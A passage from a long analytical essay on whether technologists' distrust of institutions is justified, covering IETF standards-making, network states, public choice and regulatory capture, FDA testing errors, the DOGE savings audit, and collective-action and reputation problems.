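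The internet's technical standards are the best example of governance that outsiders don't see. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the rules by which computers exchange data. It has no formal membership and cannot fine anyone. In July 1992 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, gave it a motto: "We reject: kings, presidents, and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." Rough consensus means that participants have considered and answered the objections to a proposal, even if some still disagree. Running code means that programmers have shown the proposal works.

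The rules for making internet standards are a constitution, although engineers don't usually call them that. Someone writes a draft, and a working group with a written charter discusses it, mostly by email. An appointed chair judges whether the group has reached rough consensus, sometimes by asking people in meetings to hum for or against. A steering group then reviews the document and decides whether to approve it. Anyone who thinks the process was unfair can appeal to the chair, then to a more senior area director, then to the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. A committee chooses the leaders, and its voting members are drawn at random from volunteers who have taken part often enough.

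Clark's motto came out of a fight over reform. A few weeks earlier, the Architecture Board had bypassed most participants when it tried to decide how to replace the internet's basic protocol. After protesting loudly, the participants moved the power to approve standards from the Board to the steering group and introduced the randomly drawn committee. They did not have to found a rival internet, and they ended up with more written procedure than before. One of the most quoted anti-authoritarian lines in computing therefore comes from a successful effort to reform an institution from within.

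The IETF's admirers are right to find it remarkable that its protocols beat a rival set that many governments, including for a time the American one, officially preferred. But the Defense Department had paid for the original protocols and had ordered its network to switch to them on 1 January 1983. The internet also needs a single list of names and addresses, which contractors maintained under agreements with the American government until 2016. Anyone can copy that list and run a different version, but hardly anyone wants to, because the same address might then lead to two different websites. Weak authority also makes upgrades slow. The IETF published a new version of the basic protocol in the 1990s, and in 2025 about half of Google's users were still connecting with the old one.

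### From forks to countries

Srinivasan's talk used software as an analogy for society. In an open-source project, he said, voice is a patch (a proposed correction) and exit is a fork. In a company, they are a turnaround plan and a start-up, and in a country, they are voting and emigration. He called the United States the Microsoft of nations and proposed "an opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology".

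His best evidence was his father, who grew up on a dirt floor in India and could not have fixed the country's economy by voting within his lifetime. His father's experience is a strong reason to let people emigrate but a much weaker reason to found new countries, because he moved to an existing one.

Srinivasan also promised that the new society would not affect anyone who preferred the old one, a point that Reason's *Tech Should Make It Easier To Escape Government Control* repeated approvingly in 2013. If Hirschman was right about who leaves first, the people who stay may be affected a good deal. Srinivasan's partial answer was that existing countries could copy whatever worked, so exit would amplify voice. This seems reasonable for something like the digital parking meters he praised in Estonia, but less convincing for policies whose results take decades to appear.

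His book *The Network State* (2022) turned the analogy into a plan for online communities to gain territory and diplomatic recognition. Members would buy land together, and each network state would have a recognised founder, a cryptocurrency and a census kept on a blockchain. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, reviewed the book in *What do I think about network states?* (2022) and described two of its examples. A sugar-free community could buy apartment buildings and gyms and would need no special legal status. A zone outside the authority of the Food and Drug Administration would need a sympathetic foreign regulator, or an American governor willing to defy the federal government.

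The plan assumes that people can copy a community, or start a better one, much as they fork a project. This is partly true. A fork copies a whole program, but a community consists mostly of relationships, which can't be copied. Buterin, in *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category*, suggests that groups could move together if each person listed the places she found acceptable and promised to go to one of them if enough others did. Srinivasan also understood that people need a shared purpose, and observed that the religious communes that demanded the most of their members lasted longest. But Hirschman argued that people who give up a lot to join something are slow to admit its faults. A demanding community may last because its members find it hard to leave, which weakens exit as a check on the community.

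Members must also be able to move. Many well-paid remote workers can, and Buterin counted 42 countries that offered visas for them in 2022. He contrasted them with the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, most of whom had no way to enter the United States or Europe. In his later essay, he calls visa and immigration restrictions the most harmful category of government regulation, and proposes that host countries give each community a fixed number of places to fill with people it vouches for. This might help some people from poor countries, but a government would have to agree first.

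The third assumption is that a community can write its rules as code. This works well for counting votes or transferring digital money, where the computer already has all the facts it needs. Hope and Ludlow (2025) argue for going further in *Farewell to Westphalia*. In Mexico, they write, a bribed or frightened notary could deprive someone of her land by changing a single document. If many computers held copies of the record, nobody could quietly change it. This would improve on a corrupt registry, but it wouldn't remove an armed man occupying the land. Code can replace some clerks, but far fewer judges and police. Hope and Ludlow accept that someone, whether or not it is a government, must still judge disputes fairly and enforce the decisions.

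The assumption that recognition will follow has the least support. Somaliland has had its own territory, government and millions of people since 1991, but for more than thirty years no member of the United Nations recognized it. Existing states have little reason to encourage new ones. Buterin reports that earlier projects sought near-full sovereignty, found that governments would not give up so much, and asked instead for the specific exemptions they needed. He thinks a host country's greatest risk is to its reputation, since a zone might do things that foreign governments or the host's voters dislike.

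Srinivasan has met this problem himself. In July 2026 a Malaysian city council revoked the business licence of Network School, his residential community, and the next day he signed an agreement with Kazakhstan (Ang, 2026, *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron*). CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026) treats the closure as proof that such communities depend on their hosts. Few organisations with several hundred residents could find another government so quickly, but he still needed a state's permission. Hillis argues in *Functional local & network sovereignties* that both Srinivasan and Buterin remain too attached to territory and recognition. A community that gave up territory and recognition would avoid the problem, but it would be an online association, which people can already form.

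### Exit as a check on power

A more modest argument for exit is that rulers behave better when people can leave. Econlib's *Is a right of exit compatible with our obligations* suggests that the American government stayed small in the early nineteenth century less because of the Constitution than because people kept moving to neighbouring territories. The essay also discusses whether exit can be too easy. In its example, the residents of a street share a snow-removal service, and a household that stopped paying could still drive on the cleared road.

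Buterin's position is close to this. He likes the idea of many places with different rules, because people could live among others who share their priorities, and ideas about government could succeed by working on a small scale rather than by winning debates. He also thinks medical regulators worry too much about the few people who might die in an experiment and too little about the many who die waiting for treatments. A place with looser rules would put pressure on those regulators.

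But Buterin argues that leaving is not enough. If everyone's first response to a national problem is to leave, nobody stays to protect the country, and the small communities depend on countries for their safety and infrastructure. He quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, who argued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 that people who flee one collapsing power may soon end up under another. Leaving also gives no protection from dangers that cross borders, such as engineered viruses or hostile superintelligent AI. He therefore wants network states to have more autonomy than today's intentional communities, but not absolute sovereignty.

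Buterin also worries about the founder's power. A member who dislikes how a large community is run may stay because her friends and work are there, so her freedom to leave does little to restrain whoever is in charge. He therefore proposes forms of voice. Members would automatically gain more say as a community grows, votes would not depend only on how many tokens people own, and randomly chosen residents of the host country might hold a fifth of the votes. According to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, Srinivasan replied that his concept was flexible enough to accommodate these changes. But that still leaves the founder to decide whether to make them, and the founder has the least to gain from doing so.

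## Institutional failures and the case for distrust

People also turn away from institutions because institutions have failed them. If each generation of technologists sees a new failure, individualism and distrust of institutions may keep coming back because they are partly justified. Economists had worked out reasons to expect such failures before most technology and AI communities existed.

### What a central authority cannot know

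Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how a society can make good use of facts that nobody knows in full. Some are scientific facts, which experts can collect. Others concern "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is standing idle. A central board can't easily gather the second kind. Statistics lump together things whose differences matter for a particular decision, and the facts may change before the board acts. Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

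That man still has to fit his plans to those of strangers, and Hayek thought prices let him do so. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to something else, though hardly any of them need to know about the mine.

Hayek argued against running a whole economy by one plan, and his argument is weaker against a regulator who enforces a rule about one kind of product. He conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but added that somebody still has to choose them. Experts can judge whether a drug shrinks tumours, but a dying patient knows better than they do how much risk she would accept for a few more months. Hayek's argument also counts against founders who want one able person in charge, because that person knows no more about local circumstances than a ministry does. It does not settle whether order can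 arise from prices without a state to enforce contracts.

### What officials want

Public choice theory applies economists' assumptions about people to voters, politicians and officials. Its best-known early statement is Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *Politics and the Economic Nexus*, they questioned the assumption that people "shift" their "psychological and moral gears" when they move from business into politics. Their basic logic requires only that people want different things, not that everyone is selfish, so it also covers altruists who disagree.

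Buchanan (2003), in *Public Choice*, describes Tullock's 1959 example of farmers who vote on repairing their local roads at everyone's expense. Suppose there are 100 farmers, and each repair costs $1,000 but is worth only $600 to the farmer who uses the road. No farmer would pay for it herself. But if 51 of them vote together to repair their own roads, the bill is $51,000, or $510 for each of the 100. Each member of the majority gains $90, while the other 49 pay $510 and get nothing. The community has spent $51,000 on repairs worth $30,600, even though every voter behaved sensibly and nobody broke a rule.

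People also spend money to win favours from government, which economists call rent seeking. If ten companies each spend $1 million lobbying for a licence that only one can have, the losers have spent $9 million without producing anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky later used similar reasoning about incentives in his account of inadequate institutions.

Buchanan complained that earlier economists had compared real markets with an imaginary government that always worked. The complaint was fair, but comparing a real regulator with an imaginary free market is the same mistake. Buchanan did not conclude that people should do without government. He and Tullock wanted very broad agreement on a constitution, and they thought majorities could then safely decide ordinary matters. He also accepted that people in office sometimes act for what they believe is the general good. His theory gives reasons to distrust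 officials with wide discretion, and it also addresses how to design institutions.

### Who gains from regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its regulation for itself, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". For example, he estimated that the American quota on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. He argued that the industry preferred a quota because a cash subsidy would attract new refiners, who would take a share, whereas a quota kept the gains with existing firms.

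On this account, the most valuable thing a government can give an industry is protection from newcomers. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Consumers far outnumber airlines, but each loses too little to make studying the policy worthwhile, and they cannot vote on it separately from other issues.

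Stigler also tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from railways. Trucks competed best over short distances, so he expected railways to fight hardest for low limits in states where the average rail journey was short. Limits were lower in those states, and higher where farmers, a powerful group, owned many trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

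Stigler's evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in his famous sentence. States with better highways also allowed heavier trucks, and he had included highways partly to measure the public's worry about road damage. The public's interest may therefore have affected the rules too. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, observe that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now identify the idea with him.

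In a milder version, which Conversable Economist (2022) summarises, the economist Sam Peltzman argues that a rule can do good on balance and still protect large companies, because they can afford to comply with it. His examples are the trials that new drugs must pass and the American banking reforms of 2010, after which many small banks closed. This version is easier to believe, and it does not imply that every regulator serves industry.

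### Why a regulator may prefer delay

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or does harm (a Type I error in statistics) or by keeping a good drug from patients (a Type II error). FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay from a libertarian foundation, argues that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an incentive to worry too much about the first kind of error. At least some of the people a bad drug kills can be identified, and newspapers write about them. The people who die for lack of a good drug lie in what the essay calls an "invisible graveyard".

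Suppose companies submit 400 drugs, of which 200 work and 200 do not. American trials are commonly designed so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing and an effective one has an 80% chance. These trials would pass 5 bad drugs and reject 40 good ones. If trials stayed the same size but the threshold were loosened to pass 20% of useless drugs, about 97.5% of effective ones would pass, so the trials would pass 40 bad drugs and reject 5 good ones.

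Which rule is better depends on how much harm each error does. For a deadly disease with no treatment, say approving a bad drug kills 10 people and withholding a good one leads to 50 deaths. For a milder disease, say the figures are 50 and 10. In the last column of the table, the assumption is that the public blames officials for every death from approving a bad drug but for only one in ten deaths from withholding a good one.

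| Disease | Rule | Deaths from bad drugs | Deaths from withheld drugs | Total deaths | Deaths officials are blamed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly | Strict | 50 | 2,000 | 2,050 | 250 |
| Deadly | Loose | 400 | 250 | 650 | 425 |
| Milder | Strict | 250 | 400 | 650 | 290 |
| Milder | Loose | 2,000 | 50 | 2,050 | 2,005 |

For the milder disease, the strict rule is better for both patients and officials. For the deadly one, officials who want to avoid blame will still choose the strict rule, and 1,400 more people will die. Even officials who are neither lazy nor corrupt will make this choice if they respond to the complaints they hear.

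Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) did this calculation much more carefully in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, using American data on how much harm each disease does. For pancreatic cancer, they found that the best threshold would let a useless drug through 27.9% of the time, over ten times the usual 2.5%. For cirrhosis, it was 16.6%. But for prostate cancer, which usually kills more slowly, it was 1.2%, so the usual threshold was too lax. They also note that the conventional thresholds came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product matters much less.

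These results are a stronger argument against a uniform threshold than against regulation. They also depend on how bad each error is judged to be, and patients, companies and officials would disagree about that. The assumption about blame is less certain than the arithmetic. Patients can draw attention to deaths caused by delay, as AIDS activists did when they protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and drug companies have strong reasons to complain about delay. The bias is probably strongest where no patients' group exists and no company has much money at stake.

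### Covid-19 tests

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually makes the first test for a new disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected it to meet the early need for COVID-19 tests in 2020. The FDA authorised the CDC's test in early February. Within days, public health laboratories reported that some of the chemicals in the kit had failed the checks they ran before using it. According to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies*, the FDA did not tell laboratories until the end of the month that they could leave out the faulty chemicals. As the virus spread, many laboratories had no usable test for weeks, and the FDA had authorised no other.

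*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found that the laboratory leading the work had few resources and no written procedures for developing a test kit. The CDC also had no agency-wide system for checking the quality of its laboratories' work. The first kit it sent out was faulty. It had a working one within two months of China publishing the virus's genome, which would have been quick without that failure.

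Hayek's argument explains this failure better than the theory of the two errors does. The inspector general's account is mostly about a bad kit and poor communication, and much less about officials who refused good tests because they feared blame. The laboratories knew almost at once that the kit didn't work, but the FDA had little contact with them. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) found that the agency was slow to realise how little testing the laboratories could do. This ignorance did much more harm because the country relied on a single test. With several tests, it could have lost one without much trouble.

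The FDA then made the opposite error. It eased its requirements, accepted every request for review, and let developers test their products on fewer patient samples or on artificial ones. It issued more than 100 authorisations by the end of May and let some tests reach the market before reviewing them. Some tests performed badly, and MedTech Dive quotes the inspector general as saying that nobody knows how many of the bad tests people used or how they affected public health.

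So within about four months the same agency had delayed testing and then allowed bad tests onto the market. The bad tests show that simply removing the review would have had drawbacks. They don't show that the first delay was worthwhile, because a test that misses some infections may still be much better than none, provided that doctors know its limits. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommended that the FDA adopt a policy on when to allow unapproved tests in an emergency. As of February 2025, GAO still listed this as only partly done, because the FDA had published draft guidance but had not made it final. Someone who distrusts institutions could reasonably find five years without a final policy more damning than the original mistake.

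### Repair and replacement

On 18 April 2020, Marc Andreessen published *It's Time to Build*, an essay about what he called a "monumental failure of institutional effectiveness". Andreessen (2020) wrote that every Western institution had been unprepared for the pandemic, and noted that New York City was asking for rain ponchos to use as medical gowns. He also described shortages of housing, university places and nuclear reactors, and blamed inertia, regulatory capture and a lack of desire to build.

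Andreessen's essay is less hostile to institutions than his later manifesto, which includes a list of enemies. Its demands would require institutions to do more. He challenged people on the left to "prove the superior model" by showing that government could build better hospitals, schools and housing, and he asked why Harvard couldn't teach a million students a year. He also told the right to fight crony capitalism and criticised companies for buying back their own shares.

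His diagnosis is less convincing than his list of complaints. Homeowners who block new flats have a strong desire to keep their street as it is. They also know that the decision affects them and can attend the hearing. Most of the people who would have lived in the flats don't know that it affects them, so, like patients who never received a drug, they don't complain.

By 2021 Andreessen was more cheerful. In a follow-up quoted by Stratechery, he congratulated the technology industry and wrote that "Technology helped save the world". He was right that video calls and new vaccines had helped a great deal. But the federal government had paid for much of the vaccine effort and had agreed to buy doses before anyone knew whether they worked. The FDA authorised the first vaccine in December 2020 under the same emergency power it had used for the CDC's broken test. The institutions that failed in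 February had helped deliver a vaccine by the end of the year, which is evidence against the view that they cannot act.

Two movements have tried to work out what makes the difference. The progress movement takes its name from a 2019 article in which Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen called for a new field of "progress studies" to find out why some places and organisations had advanced so much faster than others, and to use the answers. The abundance movement is named after *Abundance* (2025), by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. They argue that the many rules Democrats wrote to stop governments and companies from doing harm now stop governments from building the homes, railways and clean power that Democrats want. Some critics on the left reply that Klein and Thompson say too little about the power of large companies. Neither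 movement wants the state to disappear, and Klein and Thompson want it to be able to do considerably more.

The same complaint can also lead people to want to replace institutions. An essay for the Cato Institute compares Andreessen's essay with *A Time to Build*, a book that the political scholar Yuval Levin published the same year. Levin also thought that elites had failed the people who relied on them, but he wanted to revitalise existing institutions because they give people purpose and form their character. The Cato essay supports much of Levin's criticism but proposes new institutions, built with cryptocurrency and AI, that would let people manage without federal bureaucracies.

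It makes sense to choose between these programmes by asking what caused the failure. The CDC's laboratory lacked written procedures, so the obvious remedy is to write some. But if Stigler was right about the Civil Aeronautics Board, better procedures would only have helped it exclude new airlines more efficiently, and Congress needed to take away its power to do so. A replacement also needs scrutiny, because its staff will respond to incentives too, and public choice theory gives no reason to think its managers will be better people than the old officials.

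### The Department of Government Efficiency

In 2025, the United States tried a form of institutional replacement from inside the government. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) that January to cut spending and modernise federal technology, and Elon Musk led it for the first few months. Trump's order renamed the United States Digital Service, which had sent engineers into agencies since 2014 to fix their computer systems, and made it part of DOGE. DOGE instead sent teams into agencies to find contracts, grants and leases to end. GAO's *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026) counted 206 DOGE staff who held posts in the president's office up to January 2026. DOGE's formal mission ended on 4 July 2026.

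During the 2024 campaign, Musk said he could cut at least $2 trillion from the budget. DOGE eventually claimed savings of $215 billion, including $110 billion from contracts, grants and leases that it listed on a website called the Wall of Receipts. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) audited the list.

| | Claimed savings | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | $61.0 billion | No termination action on contracts that made up $27.4 billion of the claim |
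| Grants | $49.2 billion | No way to verify the method behind 96% of the claim |
| Leases | $113 million | The listed savings added up to $53.5 million, and agencies were already ending 108 of the 264 leases before DOGE existed |

DOGE said it calculated the savings from ending a contract by taking the most the agency could ever spend on it and subtracting what the agency had already committed. If an agency could spend up to $100 million on a contract and had committed $40 million, ending the contract would count as saving $60 million, even if the agency had never expected to spend more than another $10 million. DOGE followed this method for only 27.5% of the contract savings it reported.

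GAO also examined 21 defence and health contracts and found that agencies had taken back $77.8 million. DOGE had claimed $7.5 billion for the same contracts, almost a hundred times as much, according to the newsletter The Preamble. The contracts were not a representative sample, and some agencies had lowered spending limits in ways that may save more later. But Gizmodo reports that Politico had earlier reached a similar result, putting the real figure nearer to $1.4 billion for contracts on which DOGE had claimed $32.7 billion.

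Two of the contracts show what outsiders can miss. One, which DOGE marked for termination, supplied computer support to more than 700 military medical sites. After defence officials explained the work, DOGE agreed to leave the contract alone, but it continued to claim $1.7 billion in savings on its website. The other was a contract for modernising financial systems, from which the Air Force cut more than $28 million of optional work. The Air Force then extended the contract and gave the same company a new one, without competition, worth $27.4 million for the same work. Hayek would have recognised the problem, which was that the people running the contracts knew which work was necessary and a small central team could not learn it quickly from a database.

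The effect of the cuts on services is harder to measure. The administration closed the United States Agency for International Development in July 2025, after DOGE had listed more than 3,500 of its contracts as terminated. The Preamble reports that thousands of people lost their jobs, that services stopped, and that researchers have linked cuts to foreign health programmes to hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. The death figures depend on estimates of what would have happened without the cuts, so they are less certain than a count of cancelled contracts. Estimates of the "invisible graveyard", the deaths attributed to regulators delaying drugs, are uncertain for the same reason, and anyone who takes those deaths seriously should also take seriously the deaths linked to cost-cutting.

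Critics and defenders still disagreed about DOGE in late 2026. Senator Gary Peters, one of the two Democrats who asked for the audit, told Fortune (2026) that everyone supports rooting out waste and fraud but that DOGE had been slapdash and deceptive. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters & Blumenthal Release GAO Report Finding DOGE Misled Americans*, he also accused it of putting sensitive data at risk and hollowing out critical agencies. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions. Musk said in a December 2025 interview that it had been somewhat successful and had stopped spending that made no sense, but that he would not do it again. The audit gives his defence some support, because it found that a few of the savings were real. It also found one that DOGE had not claimed, about $50 million that the health department gave up on an old Covid testing contract.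 GAO agreed that publishing spending data can be valuable if the data are reliable.

DOGE's teams assumed that they could tell from outside which work an agency could do without, and the audit suggests that they often couldn't. DOGE is better evidence about that method than about whether outsiders can ever improve a government, because it was hurried and had political aims, such as ending foreign aid programmes, that had little to do with efficiency.

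### What follows from a failure

Arguments for leaving or abolishing an institution often go straight from a true story about its failure to that conclusion. They also need to show either that nobody needs what the institution does or that something else would do it better. The CDC's first test kit did not work, but the country still needed tests, so the failure did not justify having no one responsible for them. Buchanan asked what economists were comparing markets with when they said that markets had failed, and the same question applies to claims that governments have failed.

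The more important a function is, the more harm an institution does by performing it badly, and the stronger the case for reforming or replacing that institution. Defenders of institutions can overlook this, as when they answer complaints about the CDC by pointing out that testing for a new virus is vital.

Congress handled the airlines more carefully. In 1978 it began to phase out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares, which had mostly protected existing companies, and the Board closed a few years later. Congress left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of safety, because passengers can't inspect engines the way they can compare fares.

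## What institutions contribute to coordination

Critics of radical individualism argue that most voluntary exchange depends on institutions, much as airline passengers depend on safety inspectors. In their view, exchange relies on enforcement, shared standards, ways of settling disputes and peaceful transfers of power, but does not reliably supply them itself.

Suppose a farmer sells grain to a mill in another city. She and the miller have to mean the same thing by a tonne. If the grain arrives damp, somebody has to decide whether she or the carrier is to blame, and somebody has to make the miller pay if he refuses. Anyone strong enough to force him to pay could also rob them both, so people need a peaceful way to replace whoever holds that power.

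People often supply such things voluntarily, so the criticism would be false without the word "reliably". Its claim is also only that people need institutions. Many critics add that people need a state, which is a separate claim and harder to defend.

### Why people don't pay for what they all want

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that self-interested members of a large group won't contribute to a shared goal unless someone forces them or gives contributors a separate reward, even if they all agree about the goal and how to reach it. They face a *collective-action problem*, in which each person does better by not contributing, although all would do better if everyone contributed. Olson was disputing the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it.

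Suppose 100 people live behind a crumbling flood wall, and each can give $10 to repair it. Each $10 gift prevents $30 of flood damage, and the benefit is shared equally among the 100, so a giver gets back only $0.30 from her own gift. But if everybody gives, each person avoids $30 of damage and comes out $20 ahead.

| Number of others who give | Gain for someone who gives | Gain for someone who doesn't |
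|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.70 | 0 |
| 50 | 5.30 | 15.00 |
| 99 | 20.00 | 29.70 |

Whatever the others do, keeping the money is better by 9.70. If everyone reasons this way, nobody gives and the wall stays broken.

A fine of more than 9.70 makes giving the better choice if the town always fines anyone who keeps the money. With a fine of 10, someone who keeps her money while the other 99 give ends up 19.70 ahead, slightly less than the 20 she would gain by giving. If the town catches only one in four of the people who keep their money, the fine has to be more than 38.80.

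Somebody also has to pay for the enforcement. Suppose it costs 200, or 2 per person, to check who has given and to collect fines. Everyone would still be 18 ahead. But a person who refuses to pay her 2 is as safe behind the wall as everyone else, so paying for enforcement is a collective-action problem too. Self-interested volunteers won't solve it. If it costs a volunteer 1 to chase a reluctant neighbour into giving, the town gains 19 overall, but the volunteer gets back only 0.30 and loses 0.70.

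A government solves this by taxing people to pay the collector. It then controls both the money and the penalties, which worries public choice theorists. Olson's argument explains why people might need such a power, but not why they should trust whoever holds it.

Olson's argument also allows other solutions. A flood association could offer cheap insurance only to people who pay for the wall. Small groups may not need any special arrangement. If only two people lived behind the wall, each gift of 10 would return 15 to the giver, so both would give. With three people a giver would break even, and with four or more she would lose. A larger group can still get its wall repaired if one member has a large enough stake. A factory that suffers 40% of the flood damage gets back 12 for every 10 it gives, so it will pay for repairs while its neighbours contribute nothing. Olson called this a tendency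 towards "exploitation" of the great by the small.

A company that runs its business on Linux may gain enough from an improvement to pay for it, even though its rivals can use it too. This probably explains a good deal of open-source software. Technologists who have seen many such projects can reasonably doubt that every common good must be funded by taxes. But this works only where someone has a large enough stake, and Olson expected even small groups to stop contributing before they reached the best level for the group.

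Real people are also more generous than the players in the model. In experiments with games like this one, people usually start by giving around half of their money, but they give less as the rounds go on. Generosity therefore seems to need some support from rules to last.

### How easy exit weakens cooperation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes Olson's problem as a many-player prisoner's dilemma. The two-player version is useful for studying exit. Suppose two traders deal once a month. If both are honest, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the victim gets 0. In a single deal, a trader gains more by cheating, whatever the other does.

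Traders who deal with each other repeatedly can have a reason to stay honest if each will cheat forever once the other cheats. How well this threat works depends on the *discount factor*, *d*, which is how much a gain of 1 next month is worth today. Staying honest brings 3 every month, which is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*) today. Cheating now brings 5 today and 1 in every later month, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, which means *d* ≥ 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14.

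Now suppose that after each deal there is a 50% chance that the traders separate and each starts afresh with a stranger who knows nothing about the past. The threat of retaliation matters only if they stay together, so the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, below the 0.5 needed for cooperation. Over the time they trade together, honesty is now worth about 5.45 and cheating about 5.82, so cheating is the better choice even though the traders are as patient as before. In this example, cooperation breaks down once the chance of separating exceeds about 44%.

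Cooperation is harder to sustain if a cheat can leave whenever he likes. He can take 5 from one stranger after another, so no amount of patience will make him prefer the 3 he would get by cooperating. Exit removes the threat that kept people honest, which is a different problem from Hirschman's worry that it would remove the people who complain.

Exit also protects victims, since a trader who is stuck with a cheat can never gain more than 1 a month. So the remedy is to tell new partners about the cheat's record rather than to stop people from leaving. If every new partner knows about his past and refuses to trust him, separation no longer helps him, and the effective discount factor returns to 0.9. Much less reliable information is enough in this example, where honesty is the better strategy as long as each new partner has at least a one-in-nine chance of knowing.

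A reputation system works only if each record stays attached to the person. A cheat who can freely open a new account under a new name leaves the old record behind, and an honest trader whose rivals can post false complaints gets little benefit from being honest. Someone has to set and enforce lasting rules about who may open an account, who may leave a review and what happens when a trader disputes one, so a reputation system is itself an institution. Tim May hoped that reputation would replace credit agencies, but a credit agency is already a reputation system. Honest reviews mostly help strangers, so a reputation system also depends on people contributing to something that benefits others, as a flood wall does.

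### Why North and Gellner thought markets need a state

In *Institutions* (1991), the economic historian Douglass North observed that people find it easy to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, know each other's records and are few in number. But in a modern economy, most people depend on strangers they will never deal with again.

Merchants found ways to trade over long distances without much help from a state. They sent relatives abroad with the cargo and used standard weights, notaries and merchant courts. Jewish traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean shared information and collectively shunned agents who broke their commercial code. Douglass North gave these arrangements full credit, but in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990) he concluded that "a coercive third party is essential." He thought the merchants' arrangements stopped being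 enough as exchange became more complex and impersonal, because the gains from cheating grew.

North reasoned that buyers pay less when they might be cheated. If one seller in ten takes the money and disappears, a machine worth 100 is worth at most 90 to a buyer who can't tell sellers apart. An honest manufacturer whose costs are 95 will not build it, so cheating also prevents honest trades. North thought this kind of risk had largely prevented complex exchange for most of history.

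He also cited an estimate that the work of making and protecting deals, such as banking, insurance and wholesale trade, grew from 25% of American national product in 1870 to 45% in 1970. This is good evidence that coordination among strangers is expensive, but weak evidence that the state must provide it, because private firms do much of this work.

North wrote that the early modern state threatened merchants as often as it protected them. Investors won't make long-term loans where a ruler can seize their money, and he credited England's capital market to the revolution of 1688, which put Parliament above the crown. He thought a successful economy needed a state strong enough to enforce contracts but unable to rob people, and he admitted that nobody understood very well how to create one. *The New Institutionalism*, an essay on North's work, describes institutions as a form of capital, because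 people invest in them now to make better outcomes possible later. This is a reason to be cautious about abolishing them, although some, like the board that kept new airlines out, are bad investments.

In an essay for American Affairs, Farrell applies Ernest Gellner's idea of "modular man" to Silicon Valley. Gellner, a philosopher and anthropologist, used the term for someone who can join a club, a company or a church without swearing a blood oath, and can leave it again. Most people in history could not do this. Gellner thought it requires a state strong enough to stop groups from coercing people, and a society with enough independent groups to restrain the state. On this view, members of a start-up society depend on outside protection for their freedom to leave, such as police they could call if the founder tried to keep them in.

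Farrell expects people who cut out government to end up with gangsters, the tyranny of the clan or disorder. His example is Silk Road, an online drug market run by Ross Ulbricht. In October 2012 Ulbricht was assigning readings from Murray Rothbard on the site. He believed that competition would stop voluntary organisations like his from robbing, spying on or killing their users. Soon afterwards, a vendor threatened to publish the names and addresses of other vendors. Because the market was illegal, Ulbricht could not easily go to the police, and according to Farrell he paid to have the vendor murdered and then ordered more killings. Probably nobody died, since the affair seems to have begun as a scam and one supposed hit man was a federal agent. No jury convicted Ulbricht of arranging murders, but the judge who sentenced him for running the market found that he had arranged them.

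Because Silk Road was illegal, Ulbricht could not use the courts, and the state was also hunting him. People who sell legal goods rarely hire hit men, as a libertarian could fairly reply, but they can use courts, so the comparison supports Farrell's argument more than it weakens it.

Farrell also draws on an argument that North made with John Wallis and Barry Weingast about transfers of power. Politicians who lose an election develop new policies to win the next one, but only if they expect the next one to happen. Competition between firms also encourages improvement, because customers can move to a better-run rival. Competition helps less when two people claim to be in charge of the same organisation. Companies usually settle such disputes with votes by shareholders or directors and, if necessary, in court.

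Gellner believed that the balance he described arose partly by chance, from struggles between religious sects and governments a few centuries ago. One unlikely history cannot rule out other ways of reaching that balance, and Farrell accepts that any of these writers may be wrong. Given their argument, though, anyone who claims that freedom of exit exists before institutions do still has to show it.

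### What happens without formal rules

When a group has no agreed rules, power can come from friendship as well as force. Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, wrote about the American women's liberation movement, in which many groups refused on principle to have leaders or a formal structure. She argued that no group is structureless. People who work together for any length of time develop habits about who decides things, and if they haven't agreed on a procedure, a circle of friends will decide.

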